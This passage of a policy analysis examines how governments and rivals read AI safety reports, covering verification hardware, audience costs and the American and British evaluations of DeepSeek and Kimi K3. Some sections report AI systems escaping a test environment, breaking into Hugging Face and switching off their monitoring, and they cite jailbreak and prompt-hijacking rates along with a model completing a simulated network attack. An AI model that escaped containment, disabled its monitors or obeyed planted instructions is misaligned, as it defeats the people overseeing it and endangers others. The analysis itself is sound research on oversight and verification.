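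| Type of model | Uncertainty removed by the rival's own test | By the report alone | By both | Added by the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | 95% | 77% | 96% | 1 point |
| Commercial | 50% | 59% | 71% | 21 points |
| Internal or military | 0% | 42% | 42% | 42 points |

The calculation is based on the assumptions that errors in the test and the report are independent, and that the government slants its report for readers who run no tests. On these assumptions, the report on the open-weight model is the most reliable of the three and the least useful to the rival. The report on the secret system is the least reliable, but it is the rival's only evidence. The mix of audiences a report is written for matters most for the secret system, because the rival can't use its own measurements to correct the slant.

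In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, and had escaped from a restricted test environment. Outsiders could look for the flaw in FFmpeg's public code, but they could not check the escape. According to ChinaTalk, few Chinese observers loudly doubted the company's claims about what Mythos could do, even though most had no way to test them. This counts against the idea that rivals ignore what they cannot verify. But the claims came from a company rather than a government, and the observers were mostly journalists and technologists. Chinese intelligence analysts may have been more suspicious.

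The sceptical view also assumes that a rival's leaders listen to its testers. Yarhi-Milo examined more than 30,000 documents on how American officials judged Soviet intentions under Presidents Carter and Reagan, and how British officials judged Nazi Germany's. Intelligence agencies concentrated on what they knew best, the adversary's military hardware. Political leaders often gave more weight to vivid information, such as their impressions from meeting foreign leaders, even when the other side gave up nothing by providing it. They also tended to interpret new evidence to fit what they already believed, so hawks could dismiss a concession as a trick even when the other side had sacrificed something to make it.

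Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish which group judged the adversary correctly, and all three cases predate modern AI. If leaders still behave this way, a laboratory's table of failure rates may influence them less than a foreign report describing how a model deceived its operators. The report would then affect the rival's policy even if the rival's specialists learned nothing from it.

### What verification would add

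Several proposals would let a government prove some of what it now only states, which would turn signals into indices. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, sets out six layers of checks on computing that uses thousands of AI chips for months. The first three use security features inside the chips that record what they do, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power consumption. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services.

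The layers serve two purposes. Inspectors need to confirm that a country's declared models and test results are what it says they are, and that it has no undeclared models in known or hidden data centres. Test results for a declared model would mean little if a more dangerous model were running somewhere else.

An attested evaluation can do part of the first job without exposing secrets. *Attestable Audits* (Beresford, 2025) proposes a protocol that relies on trusted execution environments, areas of a processor that hide data and code even from the machine's owner. The company loads its model and the auditor loads the test, and neither sees the other's material. The hardware runs the test and sends a cryptographic statement of what ran and the result to a public registry. Users can later check that the model they are using is the one that passed.

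The test code could also report less than the full result. Suppose two governments agree on code that prints "pass", and nothing else, if a model switches off its monitoring in fewer than 5 of 100 trials. A rival would learn that the model had met the threshold, but not whether it had failed four times or never. The rival would also have to allow for chance, since four failures in 100 trials are compatible with a true rate of about 1 to 10 per cent.

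Attestation would stop a government from inventing a result, but not from choosing an easy test or keeping a bad result out of the registry. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list three requirements: the test must use the right model, protect both parties' secrets, and measure what it is meant to measure. They think the science of evaluation is too immature to guarantee the third, even if engineers solve the first two.

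The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which would put a separate processor beside each AI chip to check and restrict what the chip does. Aarne and Petrie (2025) explain in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a rival might distrust such a device because its designers could hide a weakness in it. Some people suspect the American National Security Agency of doing this with two encryption standards. One answer is to use two processors, one from each bloc, and lock the chip whenever their outputs differ.

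A rival would also worry about tampering during manufacture. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors take apart about one device in every 1,000. If somebody had compromised 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one of them, but the chance would be under 10 per cent if only 100 were compromised. Small-scale tampering matters because an attacker may need only one compromised device to extract a powerful model.

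Most of this technology did not exist in a usable form when these studies appeared.

| Mechanism | Status according to the studies |
|---|---|
| Trusted execution environments on AI chips | Exist, but may not withstand a well-resourced state |
| Attested evaluations | A proposed protocol |
| Network taps and power sensors for verification | Designs with unsolved technical problems |
| FlexHEG | A design, with estimates from under two years for one version to "several years" |
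| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Have precedents and need little preparation, but their effectiveness is unclear |
| Intelligence gathering | Exists, and needs no agreement from the other side |
| Inspectors in data centres | Possible at once if governments let them in |

Scher and Thiergart note that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. But the governments that most want to check each other's secret systems are the least likely to admit each other's inspectors. Until they do, a rival will depend mainly on its own intelligence services for information about the models it cannot test.

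### What a rival still gets from a report

Even a rival with excellent testers can learn from a report where to look. Suppose the model that switches off its monitoring does so in only one of 50 kinds of task, and in only 4 of 100 trials of that kind. A rival that tests a copy, or a similar model of its own, equally on all 50 kinds would need about 3,700 trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once. If a report names the kind of task, about 75 trials are enough. The rival does not need to trust the report to benefit, because its own tests will soon show whether the report is right.

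Reports also give some evidence of what a government cares about. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could persuade rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It treats official statements as noisy but "not valueless" evidence, since officials who stress the same goals year after year may make a benign interpretation of the country's intentions more plausible.

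A small change in belief can matter if a rival is close to a decision. In the formal model that accompanies the argument, a rival can fight a preventive war now or risk domination later. Suppose it would lose 30 points from war and 100 from domination. It then prefers war if it thinks the chance of domination is above 30 per cent. If it sees a 50 per cent chance that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, and a 70 per cent chance that the United States would then use that advantage to dominate it, the overall risk is 35 per cent and it prefers war. If years of consistent statements lowered the second figure to 56 per cent, the overall risk would fall to 28 per cent and the rival would hold back.

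An aggressive government would make the same statements as a peaceful one, so Patell and Guest look for commitments that a government would lose heavily by breaking. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 10 from dominating its rival. If it would lose only 3 by breaking a public promise of restraint, it will make the promise and later break it. If it would lose more than 10, it will keep the promise. The rival still cannot tell an aggressive government from a peaceful one, because both make the promise, but in the second case it can rely on either to keep it.

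Spending money in advance does little to show that a government is peaceful, because an aggressive government would pay at least as much to look harmless. It expects to gain from domination later, so it has even more reason than a peaceful government to avoid a preventive war. By this reasoning, an expensive testing programme is weak evidence of how a government would use overwhelming power, although it may be good evidence that the government takes accidents seriously.

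Large promises are hard to believe because AI could make a country so powerful that penalties which look severe today no longer deter it, and because the leaders who made a promise may change their minds or leave office. Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several modest measures. One is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the published specifications that describe how AI models should behave. A rival could test public models against such a specification, but could not check whether the military's versions followed it. A much more speculative idea is to house many American AI chips in a country that could seize them if the United States broke its word.

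Commitments can also backfire. An American rule limiting weapons developed with AI might reassure a rival about how the United States would use them, but it might also suggest that such weapons are close and so speed up the competition. A government that can make believable commitments also becomes easier to pressure. A rival gains little by demanding a promise it can't believe, but Patell and Guest warn that once reliable commitments are possible, adversaries may try to coerce the United States into making particular ones.

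Attested evaluations could create the same pressure. Hardware that can prove a model passed one safety test can probably prove the results of many others, so a rival might next ask for tests that reveal military capabilities. Patell and Guest recommend research into mechanisms that suit only reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty. For safety testing, this could mean hardware that runs a short, fixed list of tests and adds another only if both governments consent. A government could then refuse a further test by pointing to the agreed list, and the rival would learn less from the refusal about what the test might have found.

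## Whether publics punish leaders for false or abandoned safety claims

A rival that cannot test a secret model may still believe a government's report about it if that government would suffer politically at home for publishing a false one. Supporters and opponents of public reporting disagree about whether voters punish governments for misreporting tests or dropping safety promises. If voters do, publishing a report commits the government to the truth. Otherwise, public attention only gives it another reason to sound reassuring.

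In the earlier example of a government reporting to a rival, an ally and voters at once, the government gained a net 1 point by calling an unsafe model safe, so none of them could believe its report. If the government expected to lose more than 1 point at home for the false claim, it would tell the truth, and all three audiences could believe the report.

### How a public threat can bind a leader

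Fearon (1994) developed the idea of an audience cost in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* to explain military crises. An audience cost is the penalty a leader faces at home for abandoning a public commitment. In the model, each leader decides at every moment whether to attack, escalate or back down, and the penalty for backing down grows as the public confrontation goes on.

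Suppose two states dispute a piece of territory, and giving it up is worth −5 to one government. War is worth −3 to that government if it is resolute and −8 if it is not, so at first only a resolute government would fight, although either type could threaten to. Each week of public confrontation adds 1 point to the domestic penalty for backing down. An irresolute government that backs down after two weeks gets −7 instead of −5, so it has reason to back down early or never make the threat. The adversary can infer that a government still threatening war after two weeks is probably resolute. After four weeks, backing down is worth −9, so even an irresolute government would rather fight.

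A public threat can therefore reveal a leader's resolve or create it. Fearon concludes that the side with the stronger domestic audience, such as a democracy, is less likely to back down, and that democracies can signal their intentions more clearly. However, both governments risk committing themselves before either learns how determined the other is.

Voters may also be angry about losing the territory itself. But they would be equally angry if the leader had conceded without threatening anyone, so only the extra penalty for breaking a public commitment makes the threat more believable.

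### From military threats to claims about AI

The public can see whether a government keeps a promise to publish safety tests, much as it can see whether a leader carries out a threat. A false claim about a test result is harder to punish, because voters have to notice the claim, the truth has to come out while the officials responsible are still in office, and somebody has to gain from exposing them.

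Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that voters notice a government's claim that an unsafe model is safe. If they notice, there is a 30 per cent chance that the truth comes out before the next election, and if it does, a 60 per cent chance that a prominent politician or newspaper takes it up. The overall chance of punishment is 9 per cent. If the extra penalty for having lied is 10 points, the government expects to lose 0.9 points, slightly less than the 1 point it gains by lying. If a law made the government publish its test scripts, the chance that the truth comes out before the election might rise to 60 per cent. The expected loss would then be 1.8 points, more than the gain from lying.

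Few voters will rerun a test, so they depend on others to do it. Slantchev (2006) models two sources of information about a policy's quality in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*. These are politicians, who may distort what they say for political reasons, and the media, which are noisy and sometimes biased. Potter and Baum (2010) argue in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* that audience costs require a free press, because the public otherwise has no reliable way to learn whether a leader's foreign policy has failed.

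Even a free press and a strong opposition may do little to check some claims about AI. American senators of both parties fear that buyers will turn to Chinese models, so an opposition politician who exposes a false claim about an American model risks helping a Chinese company. A politician who shows that officials were too harsh about a Chinese model has even less to gain. So American voters are probably a weak check on how their government describes Chinese products.

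Voters can also punish officials more easily for false reassurance than for false alarm. An accident can show that a model officials called safe was never safe. If no accident happens, officials who exaggerated the danger can say their precautions worked.

### What survey experiments found

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence of audience costs, using experiments inside opinion surveys. The basic comparison was between a president who stayed out of a foreign crisis and one who threatened force and then backed down. Respondents disapproved more of the president who made the empty threat under a wide range of conditions, and the penalty grew with the level of escalation.

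Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, argue that voters may have two reasons for this disapproval. They may dislike the inconsistency, or they may dislike the president for threatening force in the first place, which the paper calls a belligerence cost. Suppose 60 per cent of people approve of a president who stays out, 52 per cent approve of one who has made a threat, and 44 per cent approve once that president backs down. Approval is 16 points lower for backing down than for staying out, but the president has already lost 8 of those points by making the threat, so only the other 8 are a reason to carry it out.

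A promise to regulate AI could divide voters in a similar way. People who oppose regulation would disapprove of a president who announced mandatory tests, and some would come back to supporting the president if the tests were dropped. A leader who depends on those voters would gain support by breaking the promise.

Voters may also care more about competence than consistency. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) reports that how much approval leaders lose after backing down depends on how competent voters think they are, and that earlier research overestimated audience costs. Suppose an AI accident would reduce a government's support by 10 points if it had called the model safe, and by 8 if it had warned that the model was dangerous. Voters would be punishing the government mainly for the accident, and only the 2-point difference would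 give it a reason to tell the truth. In the earlier example, the expected penalty for lying would fall from 1.8 points to 0.36, even with published test scripts, and the government would lie again.

Leaders can reduce the penalty by explaining why they changed course. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz reported in 2012 that presidents lost less approval for backing down if they said new information had changed their minds. Leaders can use this excuse at almost any time in AI policy, because companies release new models every few months and old test results soon become outdated. The excuse will sometimes be true, so a rival may struggle to tell a sensible revision from a broken promise.

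The penalty may also depend on the direction of the reversal. An American experiment published in 2015 found that presidents lost support for entering a conflict they had promised to avoid, but lost more for backing out of a threat. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) repeated the experiment in the summer of 2021 and found a penalty only for backing out. If AI policy works the same way, a promise to test models binds a government more than a promise to leave companies alone. A rival should then put little weight on President Trump's statement in Shenzhen opposing controls on AI.

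Even a real penalty may be too small to change what a leader does. Trager and Vavreck (2011) note in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz did not compare the penalty for backing down with the political damage from going to war. They ran two large survey experiments on representative samples and measured presidential approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war. For example, a president who would lose 5 points of approval for abandoning AI tests, but 8 if the tests let a Chinese company take the lead, would still abandon them.

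Party loyalty could protect a leader too. *Is There a Trump Effect?* (2019) examines whether Trump's own supporters would punish him for making flippant threats and then backing down. It notes that earlier research consistently found that people of all parties disapprove of leaders who risk the country's credibility. It is unknown whether people would feel as strongly about the credibility of a government laboratory.

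No published survey experiment appears to have tested how voters respond to a false or abandoned government claim about AI safety. In a useful experiment, all respondents would read about the same AI accident. Some would also read that the government had called the model safe despite failed tests, and others that it had published a warning. The difference in approval would measure the penalty for the falsehood separately from the penalty for the accident. With about 385 people in each group, researchers would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in approval from 50 to 40 per cent. But respondents would know that the claim was false, which real voters might never learn.

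### What happened in real crises

Historical research gives the theory much less support. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) looked for audience costs in crises after 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. In the few cases where audience costs played a secondary part, the public had already favoured a hard line before the leader made any threat. They found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

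Some researchers conclude that voters care more about the substance of a policy than about whether leaders do what they say. If they are right, voters who want AI tests will be angry when a government drops them, whether or not it had promised to keep them, and voters who never wanted the tests will forgive the broken promise. A rival would then learn more from what voters want than from what the government has promised them.

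Leaders also avoid promises that would trap them. Snyder and Borghard cite a study of twentieth-century crises that found no case in which a threat committed a leader who was not already committed. Leaders usually left the time, place and nature of their response vague, and they had several ways of explaining a retreat. A ministry that dropped an AI test could explain its decision in similar ways.

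| Excuse in a military crisis | Hypothetical equivalent for an AI test |
|---|---|
| The opponent's action was not the kind the threat covered | The new model is not the kind the promise covered |
| A cheap measure, such as an Olympic boycott, carried out the threat | A questionnaire to the developer counts as a test |
| A larger defence budget will answer the challenge later | Testing will start with the next model |
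| The leader deferred to neutral opinion | An expert panel advised against testing |

The historical record may understate audience costs, because leaders who expect severe punishment will avoid bluffing. Similarly, fear of voters might keep a ministry from ever publishing a false safety claim, so outsiders would see no punishment. Survey experiments avoid this problem by assigning the broken promise at random, but respondents know the crisis is imaginary.

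Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, fit a model of escalation to monthly records of military disputes from 1993 to 2007. They use it to estimate each country's audience costs, meaning how much it loses by backing down before its opponent does. A free press can greatly increase these costs, which supports Potter and Baum, but having a long-standing rival reduces them. Democracies with rivals have audience costs roughly similar to those of autocracies, such as China, that have legal provisions for removing the executive.

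Voters may be more forgiving of leaders who are dealing with a rival. If this also holds for safety claims, American voters will be most forgiving of statements made in the competition with China, which are the statements Beijing most needs to judge. However, the estimates come from military disputes and do not measure whether voters punish inconsistency.

### Ruling elites as an audience

An autocrat may also face an audience that can punish a broken promise. Party officials or generals can remove a leader if they can organise without being caught, and foreigners may know they have this power. Soviet officials removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 after securing the KGB's cooperation. A leader who personally controls appointments and the security services is much harder to remove.

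Military disputes from 1946 to 1999 fit this pattern. When a stable democracy made a threat or used force, the estimated chance that its target responded with military action was about 27 per cent. The chance was about the same for single-party states but 48 per cent for personal dictatorships, which suggests that targets found the dictators' threats less convincing.

Party officials can learn that their leader has abandoned a public threat even without a free press. A false failure rate in a technical report would be harder for them to spot, and they may have little interest in exposing it. They might even punish an official who embarrassed the country by publishing the accurate rate. An elite audience can therefore make a leader keep a promise without making the government's safety reports more accurate.

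### Whether a foreign reader notices the penalty

A domestic penalty makes a statement credible abroad only if foreign readers know about the penalty. Snyder and Borghard doubt that authoritarian leaders understand how voters constrain a democratic leader. In the Cuban missile crisis, one of the examples that inspired Fearon's theory, President Kennedy announced the blockade on television. But historians have found little sign that Khrushchev seriously considered American domestic politics.

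*Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) tested this question with 1,404 Americans in October 2025. Respondents read about a country in dispute with the United States over a military base. In one version, its leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing. In the other, the leader made no threat. The share of respondents who thought the leader's own people would approve was 28.6 percentage points lower after the empty threat than after no threat.

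The expected penalty was 27.1 points for a democracy and 30 for a dictatorship, a difference that was not statistically significant. The threat also raised the share of respondents who thought an attack likely before they learned the outcome, by 21.8 points for the democracy and 23.7 for the dictatorship. These results suggest that ordinary Americans would not treat a democracy's statements as especially binding. They are weaker evidence about Chinese officials, who have their own information and beliefs about American politics.

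The size of the penalty also matters to readers. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) ran experiments with 1,707 American adults on the four kinds of cost that CSET applies to AI policy. One of these, tied hands, includes domestic penalties for breaking a promise. Respondents read that a country had threatened war over territory and that the threat carried no cost, a low cost or a high cost. They then rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry out the threat.

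| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands: paid only if the country breaks its word | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Sunk: already paid and unrecoverable | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment: paid over time, whatever happens | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible: already paid, but recovered if the country keeps its word | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

In the experiments, a small loss improved credibility only when the country could recover it by keeping its word. With tied hands, where a country loses something only if it breaks its promise, a large loss helped but a small one did not. If foreign officials react as these respondents did, a rival that expects voters to complain only briefly about an abandoned safety promise will trust that promise no more than one that carries no penalty. The experiments used an abstract dispute and told respondents exactly how large the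 loss was, so they probably exaggerate how clearly a real reader would see its size.

Reducible costs may explain part of what happened in the Cuban missile crisis. Shortly before Khrushchev proposed a settlement, he received a report that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. The cost of those preparations was reducible because they would be useful in a war, though mostly wasted otherwise. A government that warns of escaping AI models could similarly isolate its own networks first. That work would be useful if the danger was real, so a rival could take it as better evidence than the warning alone.

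### The reversals of 2025

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety-test results to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Later that year the British and American AI safety institutes dropped "safety" from their names.

None of these changes is a good test of audience costs, because the leaders who abandoned the commitments had not made them. Trump had campaigned against Biden's order, so he kept his word by revoking it. A Conservative government founded the British institute, and a Labour government renamed it. Fearon's theory therefore predicts no penalty for inconsistency in either country. A rival could still conclude that an American reporting duty created by executive order may not survive a change of president.

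It is hard to find an election defeat, a resignation or a lost legislative vote that anyone has traced to these changes, which is some evidence that voters did not care much about the policies themselves. The British case is especially weak evidence of indifference, because the institute kept testing models under its new name and voters had lost little.

A closer test came in June 2026, when the Trump administration decided to stop its own testing centre from issuing reports. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had asked for findings that the centre could supply. Senator Budd and Representative Khanna both complained, which suggests that politicians in both parties saw an advantage in exposing the change.

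It is less clear whether voters noticed. The midterm exit poll cannot show this, because its answers covered both AI and data centres, and a voter angry about a local data centre may never have heard of the testing centre. Even a poll showing strong support for safety tests would measure what voters want from the government, but not how they would treat a government that broke its word.

If Trump was responding to voters when he later promised joint guardrails with China, he was probably responding to their worries about AI, as Snyder and Borghard would expect. The episode is poor evidence that voters wanted to punish a broken promise about publishing tests.

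### When voters make a report more informative

In the earlier model of reporting bias, public attention raises c, the penalty for misreporting, which makes a report more informative. But it also raises σx², readers' uncertainty about the government's motives, which makes the report less informative. Suppose a report removes 59 per cent of a rival's uncertainty before voters pay attention, with c at 1 and σx² at 2. If their attention raises σx² to 4, c has to rise by about 41 per cent for the report to stay as informative. If c doubles, the report removes 68 per cent of the uncertainty. If c rises by only a fifth, it removes 55 per cent.

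A government is most likely to face a large public penalty for a false safety claim when it publishes an exact result for a model that outsiders can test. If officials report 4 failures in 100 trials and a newspaper's experts find 30, the officials will struggle to explain the difference. They run little risk of this when they say a military system is "under control", even if millions of voters hear them. A rival reading such a statement has to allow for the government's wish to calm the public, and the threat of public punishment gives the rival little protection against a lie.

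An approaching election strengthens both effects, because the opposition searches harder for mistakes while the government has more reason to hide them. A change of government may help a rival more. New ministers can read the unpublished results and blame their predecessors for any false assurance at little political risk. If they repeat the assurance after reading those results, a rival has somewhat better reason to believe it, unless the new government is as keen as the last to sell the country's AI models abroad.

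## What American and British evaluations tell each audience

If officials slant a safety report for voters or foreign buyers, it may show in which models they test, which comparison they put first and which results they leave out. These choices can also have ordinary technical reasons. A laboratory might skip a test because officials feared the result, or because it had only a week for testing. The American and British evaluations of 2025 and 2026 contain enough detail to weigh the two explanations for particular choices.

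### DeepSeek, September 2025

On 30 September 2025 CAISI, the American testing centre, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the centre to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results, and the centre called these models "adversary AI", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*.

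NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported how three DeepSeek models compared with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies.

| Measure | Result | Likeliest users |
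|---|---|---|
| Capability | The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best | Buyers, voters |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average at similar performance | Buyers |
| Hijacking (an attacker plants instructions in material the AI agent reads) | DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as leading American models to obey | Buyers, Chinese engineers and regulators |
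| Jailbreaking (a prompt gets a model past its safeguards) | DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of malicious requests, American models 8% | Buyers, Chinese engineers and regulators |
| Party narratives | DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading ones | Legislators, voters |
| Adoption | Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000% since January | Legislators |

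The jailbreak gap is the most striking result, and part of it may come from how CAISI accessed the models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran models from their weights instead of using the developers' services. But OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of GPT-5 and Opus 4 secret, so CAISI presumably accessed those models through the companies, perhaps with the companies' filters in place.

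If the American models answered 40 per cent of the requests and a filter blocked four-fifths of those answers, the result would be the same 8 per cent. The comparison is fair for a business that plans to download DeepSeek and run it without extra protection, because it will get the model without a filter. The comparison is less informative for a Chinese official who wants to know how well each country trains its models to refuse.

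The cost finding looks designed for buyers, since DeepSeek was well known for being cheap. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, CAISI compared DeepSeek's V3.1 with a smaller American model of similar performance and acknowledged the limits of the comparison. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model, which was cheaper, as GPT-5 mini. Matching the models on performance is technically sound, because a cheap model that fails more often may not save money. But in its summary, NIST generalized from this one pairing to say that DeepSeek's models lag behind American ones on cost.

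Later British tests of other models found the opposite on price. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compared prices on cyber tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28. These findings do not contradict CAISI's, because the models and tasks were different, but a buyer who read only one report could easily draw the wrong conclusion about prices in general.

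NIST wrote that adoption of DeepSeek's models lagged behind that of American companies' models but was growing fast. The lag reassures buyers who prefer the market leader, while the growth gives legislators a reason to fund more testing. CAISI also had a routine reason to report both, since one of its assigned jobs is to track the spread of foreign AI.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, went well beyond the test results when he called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted" in the same announcement. CAISI had tested three models from one Chinese company, so its results cannot show that French or Canadian models are dangerous. A rival's analysts can easily discount such a remark because it is quoted and attributed to a politician. They would find it harder to correct for NIST's own opening sentence, which lists cost and adoption alongside security as if the evidence for each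 were equally strong.

There is little evidence of what Congress did with the evaluation. Axios quoted one reaction, that it "confirms what people have long warned" about Chinese models. Senator Budd's and Representative Khanna's complaints in 2026 both concerned the kinds of findings that serve buyers and voters.

An official Chinese rebuttal is hard to find. Chinese developers' general answer to complaints about weak safeguards is that security teams can inspect, modify and deploy open-weight models for defence. Answering more requests counts against a model in a jailbreak test, but it can also make the model more useful to defenders. Reuters' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* gives an example that supports the developers' case. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face used China's GLM-5.2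 to analyse the intrusion because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful.

The two security findings are probably the most useful to Chinese officials. DeepSeek's engineers can run known attacks on their own models and see whether a new version resists them better. Officials would learn little from the measure of party narratives, since they already know what Chinese regulators expect of a chatbot.

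CAISI's later work on party narratives complicates the message for foreign buyers. The security news site iHLS reports that the DeepSeek evaluation used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics and found the same behaviour in English and Chinese. In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its answers agreed with about 26 per cent of party talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI warned that these scores were not directly comparable with those in the DeepSeek report because it had expanded the set of questions. Its decision to publish the Spanish and Arabic results suggests that it was not only trying to frighten foreign buyers.

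CAISI has also tried to correct for selective reporting by Chinese developers. It compared DeepSeek V4's results on benchmarks the company had chosen to report with its results on benchmarks the company had not. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to rule out errors in its own set-up. When it assessed GLM-5.2, it noted that the developer had reported nothing on the security of agents. These checks make it harder for a company to mislead readers by publishing only its best scores. But CAISI chose the additional benchmarks, so a sceptical reader in Beijing also has to decide how far to trust that selection.

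### Kimi K3: one set of results, two publishers

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. American officials and Anthropic accused the company of distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of American ones. Moonshot denied this, according to Liu (2026), in *What is China's Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled by it?* Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and a place on the Entity List, an American trade blacklist, were "on the table", as Thorbecke reports in *Kimi panic is a Sputnik moment for 'Open' AI*. But Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, cites researchers who said there was no evidence for the accusation.

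On 23 July, in the middle of this dispute, the British and American testers published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used two main tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model can get in turning 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. "The Last Ones" is a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

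| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% on average |
| Gained full control of the target | 0 of 41 | Not stated | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The institutes gave rounded scores for the two Chinese models. The decimal figures and the American average come from Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

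Both governments published the assessment under the same title, and AISI added a one-sentence summary on its blog. Readers can compare these texts with what politicians in Washington were saying that month.

| Point | Text on NIST's site | AISI's summary | Statements by Bessent |
|---|---|---|---|
| K3 against the leaders | "Significantly below" them | AISI says K3 trails leading American closed models | — |
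| K3 against other open models | Above GLM-5.2 | — | — |
| K3's safeguards | Did not stop it attempting attacks | — | — |
| Distillation | — | — | Accuses Chinese firms of theft |
| What to do | — | — | Sanctions are possible |

The two institutes differ very little. NIST's first finding compares K3 with the "most recent frontier cyber-capable models" and mentions their nationality only later, whereas the British sentence calls them American immediately. The first finding was the obvious place for American officials to advertise their country's products, and they did not use it that way.

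The politicians and the testers differed much more. Bessent was threatening penalties while his own government's testers reported that K3 was far behind. The testers opened with K3's rank, but officials who wanted to justify a crackdown could have opened with two other findings in the report. K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, so it can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it has initial access, and its safeguards did nothing to prevent this.

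Journalists then used the results for different purposes. Shen wrote that the results challenged Washington's anxiety about Chinese AI, which would suit Chinese officials arguing against sanctions. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain the gap, which suits the American accusation.

The text does not name the American models. CAISI had named American models in the DeepSeek evaluation, so it had no fixed rule against naming them. The companies might have asked for anonymity in return for switching off their safeguards, or CAISI might have become cautious after the June instruction to stop publishing. Neither explanation has been confirmed.

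Leaving the models unnamed probably hid little from China. AISI had published a chart of results from the same simulated network only days earlier. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led that chart, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. A reader who compares the two publications can make a good guess at the unnamed models. The average does hide any difference between them, since 76 per cent could mean two models at 76, or one at 90 and another at 62.

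The institutes also tested the two countries' models under different conditions. They switched off the American models' safeguards, because refusals would make a model look less capable than it is. They left K3's safeguards on and found that these did not interfere with the tests. They noted that the public versions of the American models have safeguards, but did not report how well those work. GAO's success against leading American chatbots suggests that buyers should not assume the safeguards work well.

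If CAISI did leave the filters on in the DeepSeek evaluation, it made the opposite choice there. American models look safer when tested with their filters and more powerful when tested without them. Each choice suits the question the testers were asking, but each also makes American products look better. The two reports don't provide enough evidence to distinguish a technical motive from a commercial one.

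### A large gap or a few months

How large China's lag appears depends heavily on whether a report measures it in scores or in time. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent against an American average of 76, which looks like a large gap. In its own analysis that July, AISI measured the gap in time. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as an Anthropic model from February 2026 on short cyber tasks and one from November 2025 on simulated networks. This put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, whereas the open-weight models of early to mid-2025 had been six to ten months behind.

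Both descriptions can be accurate. American models improved unusually fast in April 2026, so a model can be a few months behind the leader and still have less than a third of its score. Voters who want to hear that their country is ahead will prefer the scores. People who defend hospitals or power stations need to know the lag in months, because it is roughly how long they have before anyone can download a model with today's most dangerous abilities. AISI cautioned that its result does not predict whether the next open-weight models will match April's jump.

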